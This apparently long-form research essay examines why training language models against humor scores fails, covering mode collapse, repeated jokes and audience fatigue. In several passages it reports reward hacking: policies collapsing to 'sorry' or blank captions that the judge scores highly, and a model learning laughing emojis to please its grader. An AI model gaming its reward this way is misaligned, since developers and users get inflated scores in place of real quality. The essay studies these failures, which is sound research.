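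The results depended mostly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. At the lowest rate, training had almost no effect. With each of five versions of the reward, more than 70% of the captions were word for word what the model would have written before training. Removing the KL penalty or comparing 32 captions at a time instead of 8 didn't help. Lange checked that the algorithm worked by rewarding captions simply for exceeding a minimum length, and that reward rose by 26%.

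At higher rates the training collapsed. The model had been writing a different caption for each of the 44 test cartoons, and now it wrote the same one for all of them. In some runs this was the word "sorry", and in others it was "myth" over and over, or blank space. The judge scored these above the 44 normal captions. When the judge's score was the only reward, its average rose from 0.85 to 1.09 at 100 times the lowest rate.

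Lange had hoped that CoVO would prevent this kind of collapse, but runs that used CoVO alone collapsed at 10 times the lowest rate, while runs that used only the judge didn't collapse until 100 times. The scores of ordinary captions suggest a reason. The relevance part of CoVO averaged about −2.37 for human captions and for those from every version of the model, so it hardly distinguished between them. Nearly all the variation in CoVO came from surprise, which may have let an irrelevant "sorry" score well.

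CoVO correctly ranked human captions above the fine-tuned model's, with averages of 0.89 and −0.67, whereas the judge scored the model's captions slightly higher. The CoVO scores differed because people write less predictable captions than the model does. Training the model to raise its CoVO score then produced unpredictable captions that weren't funny, so a score that separates good existing jokes from bad ones can still be a poor training target.

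Lange tried to fix the judge by adding blank captions, repeated words and similar junk to its training data, all labeled with a funniness of zero. The judge learned to separate this junk from real captions 99.9% of the time, but its accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62% in that test. It still scored "sorry" higher than natural captions, so Lange gave up on this fix.

Other training methods did no better. PPO improved the score slightly for the first 50 steps and then lost the gain. One round of DPO raised the combined reward, almost entirely through CoVO. Further rounds undid the improvement and caused a problem that would have been easy to miss, because captions still looked normal at the sampling setting Lange used for testing. When Lange sampled with more randomness than usual, the captions became 2.5 times as long, and with slightly less randomness they turned into a jumble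 of languages.

The thesis's second task shows the missing resolution more clearly. The model had to make a news headline funny by changing one word. In a headline about how migration from Puerto Rico could shape Florida politics, someone changed "Florida" to "tree". People rated the result 0.4 out of 3, while a judge trained for the task predicted 2.94. In another headline, Donald Trump presses a red button and a butler brings a Coke. Someone changed "Coke" to "comb", and people, who presumably knew the jokes about Trump's hair, rated it 2.6, but the judge predicted 0.23. Both changes are unexpected, but only "comb" gives the headline a second meaning.

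Lange then surveyed 46 people, who each ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons. Human captions came first 66% of the time, captions from the fine-tuned model 19%, and captions from the model trained with reinforcement learning 15%. But Lange's judge rated the models' captions above human ones about 60% of the time.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare the models with different human captions. The judge's comparison used a general sample of contest entries, most of which aren't very funny, while the survey used captions from the top tenth. A bland but competent caption could beat the average entry and still lose to one of the best. But the judge seemed to reward conventional captions, so its 60% isn't good evidence that the models beat even the average entry.

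The survey also reveals little about how reinforcement learning changed the captions. Lange used the model trained at the lowest rate, which had hardly changed, so people had little reason to prefer either version. Nobody rated captions from a run that had changed more but hadn't yet collapsed. If the captions got funnier for a while before turning into "sorry", as the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments would suggest, Lange would have missed it. The thesis makes a strong case that this reward was unsafe to optimize hard, but a weaker case that it was useless.

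*HumorGen* found a similar plateau with a different method. Two larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, Llama 3.3 ranked them, and the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on the ten best for each prompt. They then tried DPO and an offline version of GRPO, which learned from the same fixed set of jokes. *HumorGen* reports that neither improved on the fine-tuned model. DPO left the rating essentially unchanged, at 1,124 compared with 1,128 before. Preference training might still help with jokes in other setups. The fine-tuned model had already learned from Llama's favorites, and Llama also judged the final contest, so there may have been little left to gain from its preferences.

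### Predicting laughter

*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, October 2026) used a more natural task. Larson wanted a model that could be good-humored in ordinary conversation, so the policy chatted with another model while they did office jobs such as sorting a supply closet. The partner sometimes teased, complained or joked. Larson did not instruct the policy to be funny.

Larson first considered a reward for surprise that makes sense. A language model predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, and a second program turned both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The policy's reply would pass if it was far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with the twist. In a test, 12 of 50 witty replies passed, as did 13 of 50 nonsense replies that Larson made by shuffling the words of real ones.

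A filter that measured fluency caught all the shuffled replies. But a later reward that combined the two tests also rejected some of the witty replies and failed other checks, so Larson never used it in training. Wit and nonsense can both be improbable, which makes it hard for a filter to remove nonsense without also removing some wit.

The reward that Larson did use came from an "audience model", which continued the conversation as the other participant. The more likely its next message was to begin with laughter, the higher the reward. This seems closer to what a comedian wants than a score out of 10. But people often laugh after someone else laughs, and the audience model had learned this. Adding "Haha!" to the policy's message raised the log probability of laughter by 6.36 nats on average, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 580. Adding "Okay." had no effect, and "Nice!"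 only about tripled it.

Larson first tried deleting the policy's laughter from the conversation before the audience model read it. The partner's laughter also raised the policy's score, so Larson then deleted laughter from both speakers. This stopped most of the tricks, but three emojis and the emoticon "xD", which weren't on the deletion list, still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats.

Larson found these weaknesses by planting the cues. The policy didn't discover them during training, and the uncovered symbols hardly appeared in about 150,000 of its messages. The weaknesses therefore show a risk in the reward but don't explain the training results. Kimi, by contrast, did learn to use laughing emojis during training. Although the two graders worked differently, both treated a sign of amusement as evidence that something amusing had happened.

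Larson ran GRPO three times, with Qwen3-30B as the policy, and fixed the targets for each run in advance. To measure success, Larson gave each conversation a combined score:

$$C = F\,(1 - S)\,(1 + 0.5\,T)\,B$$

$F$ is the share of replies that stay on topic, $S$ measures how much the policy repeats itself, and $B$ is 0 if any reply contains Chinese characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise. $T$ is the predicted laughter, scaled so that 18.4 nats equal one point.

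In the final run, the combined score rose from 0.652 to 0.742, well above its target. Predicted laughter rose by 0.0092, short of the target of 0.015. In two further tests with new conversations, it rose by 0.0148 and 0.0086, also below the target.

Little of the improvement in $C$ came from humor. Since $T$ counts half and the other factors can't exceed 1, a rise of 0.0092 in $T$ adds at most about 0.005 to $C$. The remaining 0.085 or so came from staying on topic, repeating less and avoiding banned text. The number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. Someone who saw only the combined score might wrongly think the model had become much better at banter.

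Converted back into nats, the gain in $T$ was about 0.17, which makes laughter roughly 18% more likely. The target would have required an increase of about 32%. Before the repair, a single "Haha!" added nearly 40 times as much to $T$ as the training did. In Larson's first run, the log probability of laughter averaged about −14, or roughly one in a million. A slight increase from one in a million may not correspond to anything people would feel.

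Random variation in the audience model may have hidden useful differences. When Larson sent it 200 requests at once, its scores for identical text typically differed by 1.4 to 1.7 nats, at least eight times the average gain from training. During training, Larson sent only 24 at once, so the variation may have been smaller. Laughter still didn't rise measurably in the second run, when its weight was increased to 60% of the reward.

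No people rated the conversations, so we don't know whether the final model was funnier. Larson compared the audience model with another scorer, trained on the *New Yorker* votes, and found that the two tended to rank replies in opposite orders. A policy trained on one would therefore score lower on the other, and skill at judging captions evidently doesn't carry over to office chat. Larson favored the audience model after reading some of the disputed replies, but this preference reflects only one person's taste.

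### What people voted for

The joke-writing contest that Tikhonov and Ivanov entered, MWAHAHA ("Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate"), gives better evidence because people judged the jokes. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 teams submitted systems. To discourage memorized jokes, the organizers required each joke to refer to a recent news headline or to include an unusual pair of words. The teams used many methods, including reinforcement learning and picking the best of many candidates.

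The organizers also entered Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt as a baseline. It tied for first place in every part of the contest. Most of the elaborate systems scored higher, but by margins too small to be reliable.

According to MWAHAHA's *Results* page, members of the public and paid raters saw two jokes at a time and picked the funnier one. The organizers turned the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, and systems shared a rank when the votes couldn't separate them. Nine systems shared first place in English, including Tikhonov and Ivanov's, which had a rating of 1,041, while the baseline, a simple prompt, had 1,081. On the Elo scale, that 40-point gap means their system would win about 44% of contests against the baseline. Their system was 28 points ahead of the baseline in Chinese and 49 points behind in Spanish. Their version of best-of-n was a respectable method, but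 the contest doesn't show that it worked better than simply asking a good model for a joke.

*RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) describes another elaborate system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned a joke using examples from a collection of 98 jokes, wrote 12 versions and criticized them. An LLM judge then picked one, using a rubric that covered surprise, resolution and harmlessness. The system was rated below the baseline in English (1,045 to 1,081) and Chinese (1,045 to 1,053), but above it in Spanish (1,182 to 1,140), where it had the highest rating of any system. The 42-point lead over the baseline in Spanish means an expected win rate of 56%, but there were too few votes to rule out chance.

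That system and the baseline used different language models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra steps helped. Šuppa and colleagues thought that writing 12 candidates instead of 4 made the jokes better, and that the collection of examples helped even more. They then let models choose which steps to take, for up to 36 rounds, and found no consistent improvement on 12 test prompts. These were the researchers' own impressions, while the ratings in the comparison with the baseline came from people who hadn't built the system.

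Witscript, an AI joke-writing system, matched a professional comedy writer in a test before live audiences, which is evidence that machine-written jokes can be very good. Live laughter is a better measure of a joke's true value than any LLM judge's output. But Witscript follows steps that a professional writer worked out, so its success isn't evidence that training against a funniness score works. It does show that the poor results in other projects don't come from a general inability of language models to make people laugh.

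The models in MWAHAHA and in Lange's survey were also older or smaller than the best available in late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, and Lange trained a model with only 4 billion parameters. The newest models may well write better jokes with a simple prompt. But a stronger policy might also be better at finding the flaws in a scorer, so training it against one wouldn't necessarily be safer.

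### Which failures came from the scorer

Lange's "sorry" is the clearest failure of a scorer, because the caption wasn't funny even the first time. Neither were Kimi's laughing emojis, and probably neither were the absurd "bonus jokes", although only the hobbyist and a few readers judged those. Larson's shuffled replies show the same kind of error in a scorer that Larson rejected before training on it.

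In other disappointing runs the humor score hardly rose, so the problem wasn't reward hacking. At Lange's lowest learning rate the policy barely changed, and the predicted laughter in Larson's work moved by a fraction of a nat. Those runs might have needed a less noisy reward, a stronger model or longer training. Saturation is an unlikely explanation for captions, because people in Lange's survey ranked human captions first two-thirds of the time, which left the model plenty of room to improve.

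The ties in MWAHAHA are more ambiguous. Perhaps the judges that the teams used to pick jokes were too inaccurate to help, or perhaps the simple prompt was already close to the best that 2025 models could do. With more votes, some ties might also have become small wins for the elaborate systems. To separate the first two explanations, the organizers could have had people choose the funniest of a system's candidates and entered those jokes too. If those jokes had beaten the ones a judge chose, the problem would have been the judge's inaccuracy.

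None of these projects measured how an audience tires. Lange's participants ranked captions for each cartoon once, and live audiences at a comedy test usually hear each joke once. MWAHAHA's voters may have tired of jokes about the news, but their votes wouldn't show it if they tired equally of both jokes in a pair. Lange's judge scored each caption separately, so the 44th "sorry" scored as high as it would have on its own.

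Larson's reward came closest to including the exposure history $h$. It penalized the policy for reusing words from its earlier replies, and so for repeating a joke within a conversation. The penalty reset after each ten-turn conversation, so the policy could have told a returning user the same joke the next day without losing any reward.

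## Why trained models keep telling the same jokes

In early 2023, ChatGPT often repeated its jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked it for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes they got, 917 were versions of the same 25. The most common, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, came up 140 times. Three others, including the one about why scientists don't trust atoms ("they make up everything"), came up about 120 times each. At these rates, someone who asked for ten jokes in ten separate conversations would get about three matching pairs.

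All 25 jokes were already on the internet. ChatGPT told some of them many times more often than others. This counts against a possibility Jentzsch and Kersting raised, that it was picking from a fixed list, because random picks should make every joke about equally common. About half of the remaining jokes were altered versions of the 25. In one, a man puts his money in a blender because he wants to make time fly. This combines a joke about a watch in a blender with one about money in a freezer ("cold hard cash").

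### The same answers from different models

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten answers a fine-tuned model gave when asked for a funny joke. Three were still the atoms joke, and four were about a chicken that went to a séance to get to the other side. Researchers call this concentration on a few answers mode collapse, and *PRISM* (October 2026) still describes it as a general problem in trained models.

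Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

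Much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score much higher. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so there is some real sameness beyond what the shared request explains.

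Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be reflecting what people write. To check this, researchers would need metaphors from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

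The study of the 25 jokes also lacks a comparison with people, and a thousand strangers asked for a joke might tell the scarecrow one fairly often too. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares people with models from 2024 and 2026. One person's language generally varied more than one model's, and people differed from each other more than models did. This evidence is about style rather than jokes, but it suggests that the sameness doesn't only reflect human habits.

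### How a small preference takes over

Much of this concentration follows from the goal of training. Suppose a policy tells joke $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and the starting model told it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Training tries to maximize the average score minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \tau \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Without the penalty, the best policy would always tell the highest-scoring joke. Even if several jokes tied for the top score, always telling one of them would score as well as varying them, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out.

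With the penalty, consider moving a little probability from one joke to another. At the best policy, no such move can help, so a bit of extra probability must be worth the same amount $c$ on every joke:

$$r(y) - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \tau = c$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and choosing $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

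The odds between two jokes A and B are therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\tau}$$

Suppose the starting model told A and B equally often, A's score is 0.5 higher, and $\tau$ is 0.1, the value Lanchantin and colleagues used in their training. The odds of the policy telling A rather than B become $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, so it would tell A 99.3% of the time when choosing between the two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.5 means that only 62% of raters prefer A. If $\tau$ were 1, the policy would tell A 62% of the time, matching the raters. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power.

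The effect is weaker when a joke has more rivals. If 100 jokes start out equally likely and one leads all the others by 0.5, it ends up with 60% of the output. With 1,000 jokes, it gets 13%, which is close to the scarecrow joke's share in 2023. (ChatGPT's real scores aren't public, so the match may be a coincidence.)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output keeps some probability. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a joke that appears once in 149 tellings still has some probability, but few users will hear it. Developers could raise $\tau$, but then the policy would stay closer to the starting model, including its bad jokes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that maximizing the average score creates a pressure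 toward collapse, which the penalty merely opposes.

The policy also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If raters like A and B equally but the reward model wrongly scores A 0.5 higher, the policy still favors A by 148 to 1. Such mistakes are likely. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models agreed less with people when people liked the answers about equally.

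The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may miss, even badly, as when Lange's model wrote the same caption for all 44 cartoons. But the formula shows that a model can concentrate on a few jokes even when the training algorithm has no fault. This is because the goal adds up the scores of separate answers, and a joke's score doesn't fall when the policy tells it more often.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

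Raters may make this worse by preferring text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as

$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is how good the answer really is. The second term rewards text that the starting model finds likely, and $\alpha$ measures the strength of the bias. (Their full formula also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer wins.) Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

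$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\tau}\; e^{q(y)/\tau}$$

When several answers are equally good, the policy raises their original probabilities to a power greater than 1, so the most likely answers become even more likely and the others become less likely.

To measure $\alpha$, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct and checked which answer people had found more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one language model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% better odds of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs.

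It is tempting to put $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\tau = 0.1$ straight into the formula. The exponent would be 6.7, and a joke that started out twice as likely as another, equally good one would end up about 100 times as likely. But the estimate of $\alpha$ is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For jokes of 20 tokens, the matching exponent is

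$$1 + \frac{0.57}{0.1 \times 20} \approx 1.3$$

so the first joke would end up only about 2.4 times as likely as the second. For short jokes the bias therefore adds something to the concentration, but probably less than differences in score do.

The bias might not apply to jokes. The pairs came from ordinary requests for help, where a typical answer may be better because it is clearer, even if both answers are correct. A rater who recognizes the scarecrow joke might mark it down. In Lange's survey, people preferred human captions to the model's more predictable ones. But people also find jokes funnier when they are easier to process, and familiar wording is easy to process. Researchers could settle this by estimating $\alpha$ from votes on jokes.

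Answers become more alike even before training uses any reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems from the Tulu 3 models at successive stages of training, as 100% minus the poems' average similarity. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after the developers fine-tuned the model to imitate good answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. Imitation therefore removed more variety, though preference training nearly halved what was left. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that chat templates, the fixed markers that show a model where each message begins, also made answers more alike, even with very random sampling.

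### A joke told to a million people

In arithmetic, this kind of concentration is exactly what developers want, because a correct answer doesn't wear out. (Sameness can still do harm during training. *PRISM* explains that a model that keeps trying the same solution to a problem gets little new information from its reward.)

If a model answered a million joke requests in the proportions that Jentzsch and Kersting found, it would tell the scarecrow joke about 139,000 times. Many users would enjoy it if it was new to them. But some would come back for another joke, and others would tell it to their friends, so more and more people would already know it. The higher a joke's score, the more often the model tells it, and the sooner people have heard it. If the score comes from ratings by people hearing the joke for the first time, it stays the same even as the joke becomes familiar.

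A user who is tired of one chatbot's jokes can switch to another, but if both models tend to tell the same jokes, switching may not help.

### Asking for several jokes at once

The easiest remedy is to ask for a list. When someone asks for one joke, a collapsed model gives its most likely joke. If they ask for five, the most likely reply is a list of five different jokes. Verbalized sampling, the method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose, also asks the model to give a probability for each joke. They argue that the replies should then come closer to the variety the model learned before its later training. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its probabilities nearly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Models asked for one state at a time mostly gave California or Texas.

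People then rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Jokes | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
| A list | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| A list with probabilities | 3.01 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

For jokes, the plain list produced 93% of the improvement, so the probabilities hardly mattered, though they mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave 90% of them when asked for a list of up to 50, and 84% when it also had to give probabilities.

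Both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though larger models lost less. Asking larger models to reason first improved quality instead. Lists also take extra time and computation if the user wants only one joke.

Rewording the request is another option. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to think of the metaphor most models would give and avoid it. Among answers that expressed a clear idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. More answers were also too unclear to classify, and the researchers didn't measure quality. The new wording may have changed how the models expressed their ideas more than the ideas themselves.

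### Training for variety

Lanchantin and colleagues' diverse preference optimization changes which examples a model learns from. Ordinary preference training often takes a batch of the model's answers and contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Their method instead uses the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred example and the most common of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one, then trains with DPO as usual. A joke can therefore be the preferred example because the model rarely tells it, as long as its score is high enough.

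They first tested this by having a small Llama model invent people. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The table shows how many different values the models produced, as a percentage of valid answers and averaged over first names, cities and jobs:

| Model | Different values (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 |
| Llama, original | 24.1 |
| Llama, DPO on fresh answers | 8.5 |
| Llama, diverse preference optimization on fresh answers | 54.1 |

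The quality scores of all four were almost the same. In a second task, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Diverse preference optimization gave 74.6% more variety than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. The gain shrank when the original Llama model turned the words into paragraphs. Stories based on the new method's words had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their quality score was 2% lower. All these quality scores came from a reward model, so we don't know whether people would have noticed a difference.

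Creative preference optimization changes how much each example counts. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

$$\lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma$$

where $\delta$, $\nu$, $\xi$ and $\gamma$ are the diversity, novelty, surprise and quality of the preferred answer, and the $\lambda$s set how much each one matters. The model then learns most from winning answers that are unusual as well as good. The diversity of an answer is its average distance in meaning from the other preferred answers to the same prompt. Surprise is how unlikely another language model finds it.

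Ismayilzada and colleagues trained two small models on 42,058 pairs of answers people gave in creativity tests. Training for any one trait raised the measure of that trait the most. Adding a term for quality improved quality but reduced diversity, novelty or surprise somewhat. In a blind test with 320 comparisons on a sentence-writing task, people judged the version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than GPT-4o and the other baselines. The version that also used the quality term did slightly worse. On a separate benchmark, the trained models were more novel but lower in quality than a model that had only learned to imitate good answers. The researchers also noticed that their models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when nobody asked for it.

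Reinforcement learning can combine quality and variety in a single reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a version of GRPO in which the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity. If both run from 0 to 1, an excellent joke that nearly duplicates the rest of the group might get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while a decent and unusual one gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Strange nonsense gets no reward if the quality scorer gives it a zero, but the scorer may fail to do so, as "sorry" showed in Lange's runs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also trains for both quality and diversity, but adds labels to the prompt so that different labels produce different kinds of answers.

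*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing an output's reward by its probability, so that common outputs earn less. The policy then produces outputs in proportion to their rewards. Two jokes with scores of 1.8 and 1.2 would appear in a ratio of 3 to 2, where the usual method with $\tau = 0.1$ would give about 400 to 1. This would preserve variety, possibly too much. With *New Yorker* scores as rewards, the policy would produce an average caption about two-thirds as often as one from the top ten, and there are thousands more average captions. To avoid this, a developer would have to raise the scores of good captions relative to average ones, which would bring back some of the concentration.

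Training with rewards doesn't always reduce creativity. Deshpande and colleagues used no KL penalty when they trained models on Codenames, yet their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved slightly on eight of ten creativity benchmarks. Their two smaller models became better at reasoning but less creative. The game may have helped because each board needs a different clue, whereas a model can answer every request for "a joke" with the same joke.

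### Varied isn't the same as new

All these methods make outputs more varied, but varied outputs can still be familiar to their audience. If a chatbot told each of the 25 jokes from 2023 equally often, its answers would be more varied than ChatGPT's were, but many people would already have heard them all. Conversely, a comedian who performs the same hour in a different city every night has no variety between shows, but the jokes are new to most of each audience.

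Even a model that tells varied jokes can soon repeat itself to a returning user. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally good jokes and picks one at random each time. After 38 requests, a user is more likely than not to have heard at least one joke twice. The model would pass any test of variety, because it is equally likely to pick each joke, but it has no record of which jokes this user has heard.

The training methods also don't account for what the audience has already heard. The reward in *Creative Priming* compares answers within a group, so a policy that wrote the same 16 different jokes in every group would keep its full diversity score. An optional third factor rewards distance from a fixed set of reference answers. That would help if the set contained the scarecrow and atom jokes, but the set doesn't grow as users hear more jokes. Ismayilzada and colleagues measure novelty against other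 people's answers to the same prompt, which are also fixed. A reward for novelty to an audience would have to include the exposure history $h$.

These measures also don't show whether the audience will experience two jokes as different. All but one of ChatGPT's 1,008 jokes were a question followed by an answer. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a model trained to give more varied answers told jokes about a duck in a bar and an alligator in a vest (an "investigator"). An embedding would probably place these far from the atoms joke because their topics differ, but someone who is tired of puns may find the alligator joke just as stale.

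## Evidence that audiences tire of optimized content

Companies and political campaigns were using A/B tests to choose their wording long before language models could write jokes. They show version A to some randomly chosen people and version B to others, then keep whichever gets more clicks or money. Like a reward model fitted to first-exposure ratings, an A/B test measures how people react at the time, so the winning versions may lose their effect as people see more of them. Several organizations have reported such a decline, but few of the reports rule out other causes, such as keen early users leaving.

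### How Google measured what its users learned

The most careful measurements concern Google's search ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's researchers determined whether users who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads ("ads blindness") and whether good ads have the opposite effect ("ads sightedness").

Suppose Google shows one group of users more ads than usual. These users might click on a smaller share of ads right away, because the extra ads are less relevant, and the share might fall further as they learn to ignore ads. Running the test for months doesn't by itself separate the two effects, because the immediate effect changes with the season and with updates to the search engine, and these changes can be larger than the effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct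 for these changes with statistical models.

So they changed the experiment. Before the test, both groups see the same ads, which shows whether they behave alike. Then, for about three months, one group sees the new version and the other the old one. Finally, both groups see the same ads again. If one group now clicks less than the other, the cause must be what it saw during those three months.

This design gives no results until the end, so the researchers added a third group. Every day they pick new users at random from a large pool who normally see the old version, and show them the new version for that day only. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, a paper from Microsoft, give a simple model that shows why this works. The average result on day $t$ for people who see the new version is

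$$y_t = \alpha + \beta_t + \tau + \delta_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the usual level, $\beta_t$ is whatever is special about that day, $\tau$ is the immediate effect of the new version, and $\delta_t$ is what users have learned from it so far. The newcomers haven't learned anything yet, so subtracting their result from the long-term group's leaves only $\delta_t$. For example, suppose users of the old version click on 10 of every 100 ads, newcomers to the new version click on 9.5, and the long-term group clicks on 8.5. The immediate effect is a loss of 0.5 clicks and the learned effect is a further loss of 1. A one-day test would miss two-thirds of the damage.

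When Hohnhold and colleagues tried ten changes to the ads, users' willingness to click shifted gradually to a new level each time, roughly along an exponential curve with about the same learning rate. If half of the shift took a month (a made-up figure), a one-week test would measure only 15% of it.

Google tracked browser cookies, not people, and cookies that survive for months may belong to unusual users. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because ad quality predicted how users' behavior changed, and there is no obvious reason why ad quality would predict a bias in the cookies.

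The effects were strong on smartphones, where Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years. The size of the learned effect is less clear. In *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, Gwern quotes the original paper on one step in this reduction, which Google extended to another 10% of its traffic each week for ten weeks. Gwern reads the paper's graph as showing that clicks per ad rose by at most 20%. That rise includes the immediate gain from better ads, so the learned part was smaller.

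Gwern also argues that halving the ads without losing revenue would require users to search perhaps 50% to 70% more, since a 20% rise in clicks per ad isn't nearly enough to make up for the missing ads. But the 20% rise comes from one step in the series, while the halving comes from the whole series, so the missing revenue may be much smaller than Gwern calculates. The estimate also assumes that advertisers pay the same per click when there are fewer ads.

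Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked on drove both blindness and sightedness. Users were learning how useful Google's ads tended to be, not simply getting bored with them. A chatbot could lose its audience in the same way, because someone who has read ten weak jokes may only skim the eleventh, even if it is new and very good. The exposure history $h$ matters for both boredom and disappointment, but a disappointed audience needs better jokes rather than the different ones a bored audience needs.

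### Users who leave and users who click by mistake

If bored users leave, the ratings from those who stay can look fine. Gwern summarizes an experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of audio ads for 34 million listeners over 21 months. By the end, each extra ad per hour had reduced total listening by about 2%. Of that loss, 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, 41% from people using it on fewer days, and 41% from people not using it at all in the final month. Someone who measured only how long people listened on the days they used Pandora would have missed most of the loss.

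Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, tested different numbers of ads in LinkedIn's news feed. In Gwern's reading, most of the harm over three months was immediate rather than gradual. Gwern suggests that people may find it harder to quit a professional tool than an entertainment service, or that three months was too short for a gradual effect to appear.

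An early rise in clicks can also fade because it was never a sign of approval. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's msn.com, which replaced a button for the email site Outlook.com with one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers, who stopped the test early to avoid annoying users, think that people kept clicking the button because they expected it to open Outlook.com, until they learned that it had changed. A graph of the clicks would look as if people had liked the new button and then tired of it.

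### The Obama campaign's emails

Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign raised most of its $690 million in online donations through emails. According to Bloomberg Businessweek (2012), staff often wrote as many as 18 versions of a message, tested them on subscribers, and sent the winner to tens of millions of people. One winning subject line, "I will be outspent", brought in more than $2.6 million. Casual subject lines such as "Hey" did well, and so did mild swearing and ugly yellow highlighting.

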